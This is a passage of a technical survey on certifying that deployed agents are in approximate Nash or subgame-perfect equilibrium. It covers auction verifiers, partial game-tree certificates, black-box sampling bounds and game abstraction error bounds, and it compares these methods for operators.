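This gives an upper bound only in the limit. Pieroth and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations grows and the grid gets finer, the estimate eventually reaches or exceeds the largest gain from any deterministic deviation that responds smoothly to its signals. The proof requires that payoffs be continuous and that the signals and the other players' strategies be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the input causes at most a proportional change in the output.

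Their counterexample shows why the other players' strategies need this condition. A leader picks a number, and a follower gives the leader a payoff of 1 if the number is exactly √2 and −1 otherwise. Every point on the grid is a fraction, so the verifier never tries √2 and reports a best payoff of −1, however fine the grid is.

Auctions of indivisible items violate the continuity condition, because a tiny increase in a bid can win the whole item. Pieroth and colleagues therefore test the verifier on auctions with known equilibria. It overestimates the gain when it runs too few simulations, because the deviation with the highest average often scored well by chance. A coarse grid can make it underestimate the gain. For learned strategies in a four-stage first-price auction, the average estimate was −0.0016, although a true deviation gain is never negative. The estimates are therefore good evidence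 that the gain is small, but a single run doesn't guarantee it.

The verifier is still useful when the learned strategies match no known equilibrium. In a two-stage second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, two of three identical bidders learned to bid higher than in the known symmetric equilibrium, and the third learned to bid lower. The verifier estimated that none of them could gain more than about 0.001 by deviating, compared with payoffs of about 0.25. The researchers found no earlier report of such an equilibrium.

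Checking a two-stage game takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, and checking a four-stage game takes about five hours. The tree grows exponentially with the number of stages, so the method suits short auctions much better than a negotiation with dozens of messages. The results cover only Nash equilibrium, partly because researchers still disagree about how to define stronger conditions for games with continuous signals and actions.

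### Proofs that leave most of the game unexplored

Another way to cover untried deviations is to bound the payoff they could bring. In *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) explore only part of a game tree. For each branch they cut off, they need a lower and an upper bound on every player's payoff. These bounds may come from the rules of the game.

The checker then calculates two payoffs for each player i. The first is the most that i could earn by deviating if every unexplored branch gave it the upper bound. The second is what i would earn by following the profile if every unexplored branch gave it the lower bound. The deviation gain satisfies

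$$g_i(\sigma)\;\le\;\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i^{\text{upper}}(\sigma_{-i},\sigma_i')-u_i^{\text{lower}}(\sigma)$$

If the right-hand side is at most ε for every player, the explored part and the strategies in it form a certificate of an ε-equilibrium. Anyone can check the certificate in time proportional to the size of the explored part.

Suppose a procurement agent can either sign a standard contract worth 0.6 to it or open a free-form negotiation, and its strategy is to sign. The negotiation may allow 10⁹⁴ different messages, but if the platform's rules cap the agent's payoff there at 0.5, the operator knows, without examining any of them, that the agent cannot gain by negotiating. If the cap is 0.7, the agent can gain at most 0.1. Without a useful cap, the operator has to explore the negotiation.

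A certificate can ignore any branch that the players would reach only if at least two of them deviated from the profile. The proof holds however badly the agents would play in those branches, so it applies only to Nash equilibrium.

#### How much of the game a proof needs

For two-player zero-sum games, Zhang and Sandholm also give an algorithm that finds an equilibrium and its certificate together. It solves the explored part of the game twice, once with each of the two payoff bounds, to find how the players would act if each were optimistic about the unexplored branches. It then explores the branches that this play reaches, and repeats the process until play reaches no unexplored branches. The next table gives results for exact equilibria. In Goofspiel, players use cards to bid for prizes, and Leduc is a miniature form of poker.

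| Game | Positions in the tree | Share explored | Share the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, visible bids | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, hidden bids | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, hidden bids, random prize order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc poker, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Hidden information and chance both make certificates larger. The version of Leduc in the table is infinite because players can keep raising forever, but the table counts only positions with up to 12 raises in a row. The algorithm found an exact equilibrium of the infinite game without searching beyond that point.

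These savings are not guaranteed. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game of repeated matching pennies in which only one player sees the other's past choices. For small ε, any certificate for this game must contain nearly the whole game tree. They also prove that finding a certificate can take time exponential in the size of the smallest one, since an algorithm without a good guide may explore the right branch last.

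When an operator has two deployed agents, their strategies are already fixed, and the task is to find a small part of the game to explore that is enough to certify them. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest such part. If a policy spreads its probability over thousands of messages, the operator has to explore or bound every one of the thousands of resulting branches.

#### When the rules are available only through play

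The first method assumes that the checker can look at any position and knows the probabilities of chance events. Zhang and Sandholm's method in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) needs only a simulator that plays the game from the start, and payoff bounds for the positions it reaches. Each playthrough adds new positions to the explored part of the game and improves the estimates of the chance probabilities.

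To allow for errors in these estimates, the method widens the payoff bounds at each chance event. If an event with k outcomes has occurred tₕ times in t playthroughs, the extra margin is the range of possible later payoffs multiplied by

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2+\ln(t^2Cn)}{2t_h}}$$

where C is the number of chance events explored so far and n is the number of players. This is Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the 2ᵏ sets of outcomes, the explored events and the players. For an event with four outcomes that has occurred in each of 10,000 playthroughs of a two-player game with 100 explored events, ρ is about 0.036.

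The bounds hold for all strategy profiles at once with probability at least 1 − 2/t². An operator could therefore apply them to deployed agents whose action probabilities it can query. If it can only watch the agents act, it can treat the non-deviating agents as additional sources of chance and estimate their behaviour in the same way.

The guaranteed gap shrinks roughly with 1/√t, so halving it takes about four times as many playthroughs. Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method with this kind of guarantee can do fundamentally better. In tests on games with 54,421 and 166,366 positions, their algorithms obtained a nontrivial guarantee after fewer playthroughs than the game had positions. "Nontrivial" here means only that the guaranteed gap was smaller than the whole range of payoffs.

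In games that are not two-player zero-sum, the strategies the algorithm finds form only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. A shared signal coordinates the players, and each must decide whether to ignore it before seeing its own instruction. This is a weaker condition than the correlated equilibrium of the traffic-light example, where a driver sees red or green before deciding.

### Solving a smaller game and bounding the difference

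Game abstraction merges similar states or actions, solves the smaller game that results, and uses the solution in the original game. Poker programs have relied on it for years, mostly without a guarantee. *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Sandholm and Singh, 2012) gives a guarantee for stochastic games with a fixed horizon that covers subgame perfection.

The bound uses the largest error that merging causes in any one-step reward, ε_R, and the corresponding error in the transition probabilities, ε_T. If no player can earn more than 1 in total, then with k steps left, the value of any strategy profile from the smaller game differs between the two games by at most

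$$f_k\le k(\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_T)$$

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the smaller game, no one-step deviation is profitable. The same deviation gains at most 2fₖ in the original game, because each of the two payoffs being compared can be off by up to fₖ. A player in the original game can deviate at all k steps and can distinguish states that the smaller game merges. Adding up the one-step gains gives a total of at most 2k fₖ.

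The bound therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If rounding prices changes each reward by at most 0.0001 and leaves the transitions exact, the bound over 20 steps is 0.08. To guarantee a gain of no more than 0.01, the error in each reward would have to stay below 0.0000125. If only the transition probabilities are wrong, the corresponding bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the players have the same options in both games.

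Adding detail to an abstraction can make the resulting strategy worse. In an example from Sandholm and Singh, an attacker chooses location A or B, and a defender can guard A, guard B or stand between them. Guarding the right location gives the defender 2 and the attacker 0, guarding the wrong one reverses these payoffs, and standing between gives each 1. If the abstraction leaves out attacks on B, the defender guards A, and an attacker in the original game gains 2 by switching to B. Leaving out the option to guard A as well makes the abstraction less detailed, but the defender then stands between the locations, which is an equilibrium strategy in the original game.

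Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds* (2018), extend such guarantees to games with hidden information and any number of players. They also give the first bounds for approximate equilibria of the smaller game, which matters because an exact equilibrium often takes too much computation to find. They note that earlier guarantees required structural assumptions that the best abstraction methods in practice do not satisfy. They replace these assumptions with an exact breakdown of the error, but it depends on the particular strategies, so it is available only after the smaller game is solved.

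These results apply to strategies that act the same way in merged states. The guarantee therefore covers a neural policy only if an operator limits the policy's input to information kept in the smaller game, such as a rounded price.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what the operator has to know in advance.

| Method | What the operator needs | Deviations covered | What the result concerns |
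|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list | A simulator with the frozen agents | Those on the list | Nash equilibrium against the list; subgame perfection if the list has every one-step deviation |
| Auction sampling (Pieroth and Sandholm) | Records of valuations and bids, limits on how fast bids change | All bidding rules | Nash equilibrium, for each valuation if valuations are independent |
| Multi-stage verifier (Pieroth and colleagues) | A simulator, smooth strategies and payoffs | Deterministic, smooth ones | Nash equilibrium, guaranteed only in the limit |
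| Partial tree (Zhang and Sandholm) | Payoff bounds for unexplored branches, action probabilities elsewhere | All | Nash equilibrium |
| Partial tree from play (Zhang and Sandholm) | Playthroughs from the start, payoff bounds | All | Nash equilibrium with high probability; coarse correlated for strategies it finds in general-sum games |
| Abstraction (Sandholm and Singh) | The largest errors that merging causes | All | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |

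The partial tree is probably the most promising approach for agents that negotiate in free text, because it does not require similar messages to get similar replies. But it depends on payoff bounds that the agents cannot break. Price caps, spending limits and a guaranteed right to walk away can provide these bounds if the platform itself enforces the rules.

An upper bound is most informative when compared with the gain a trained exploiter achieves. If the exploiter gains 0.08 and the certified bound is 0.10, the operator knows that the best deviation gains between 0.08 and 0.10. If the exploiter finds nothing and the bound is 0.60, the agents may be stable or badly exploitable. The operator can then narrow the gap by training a stronger exploiter, exploring more of the game or tightening the platform's rules.
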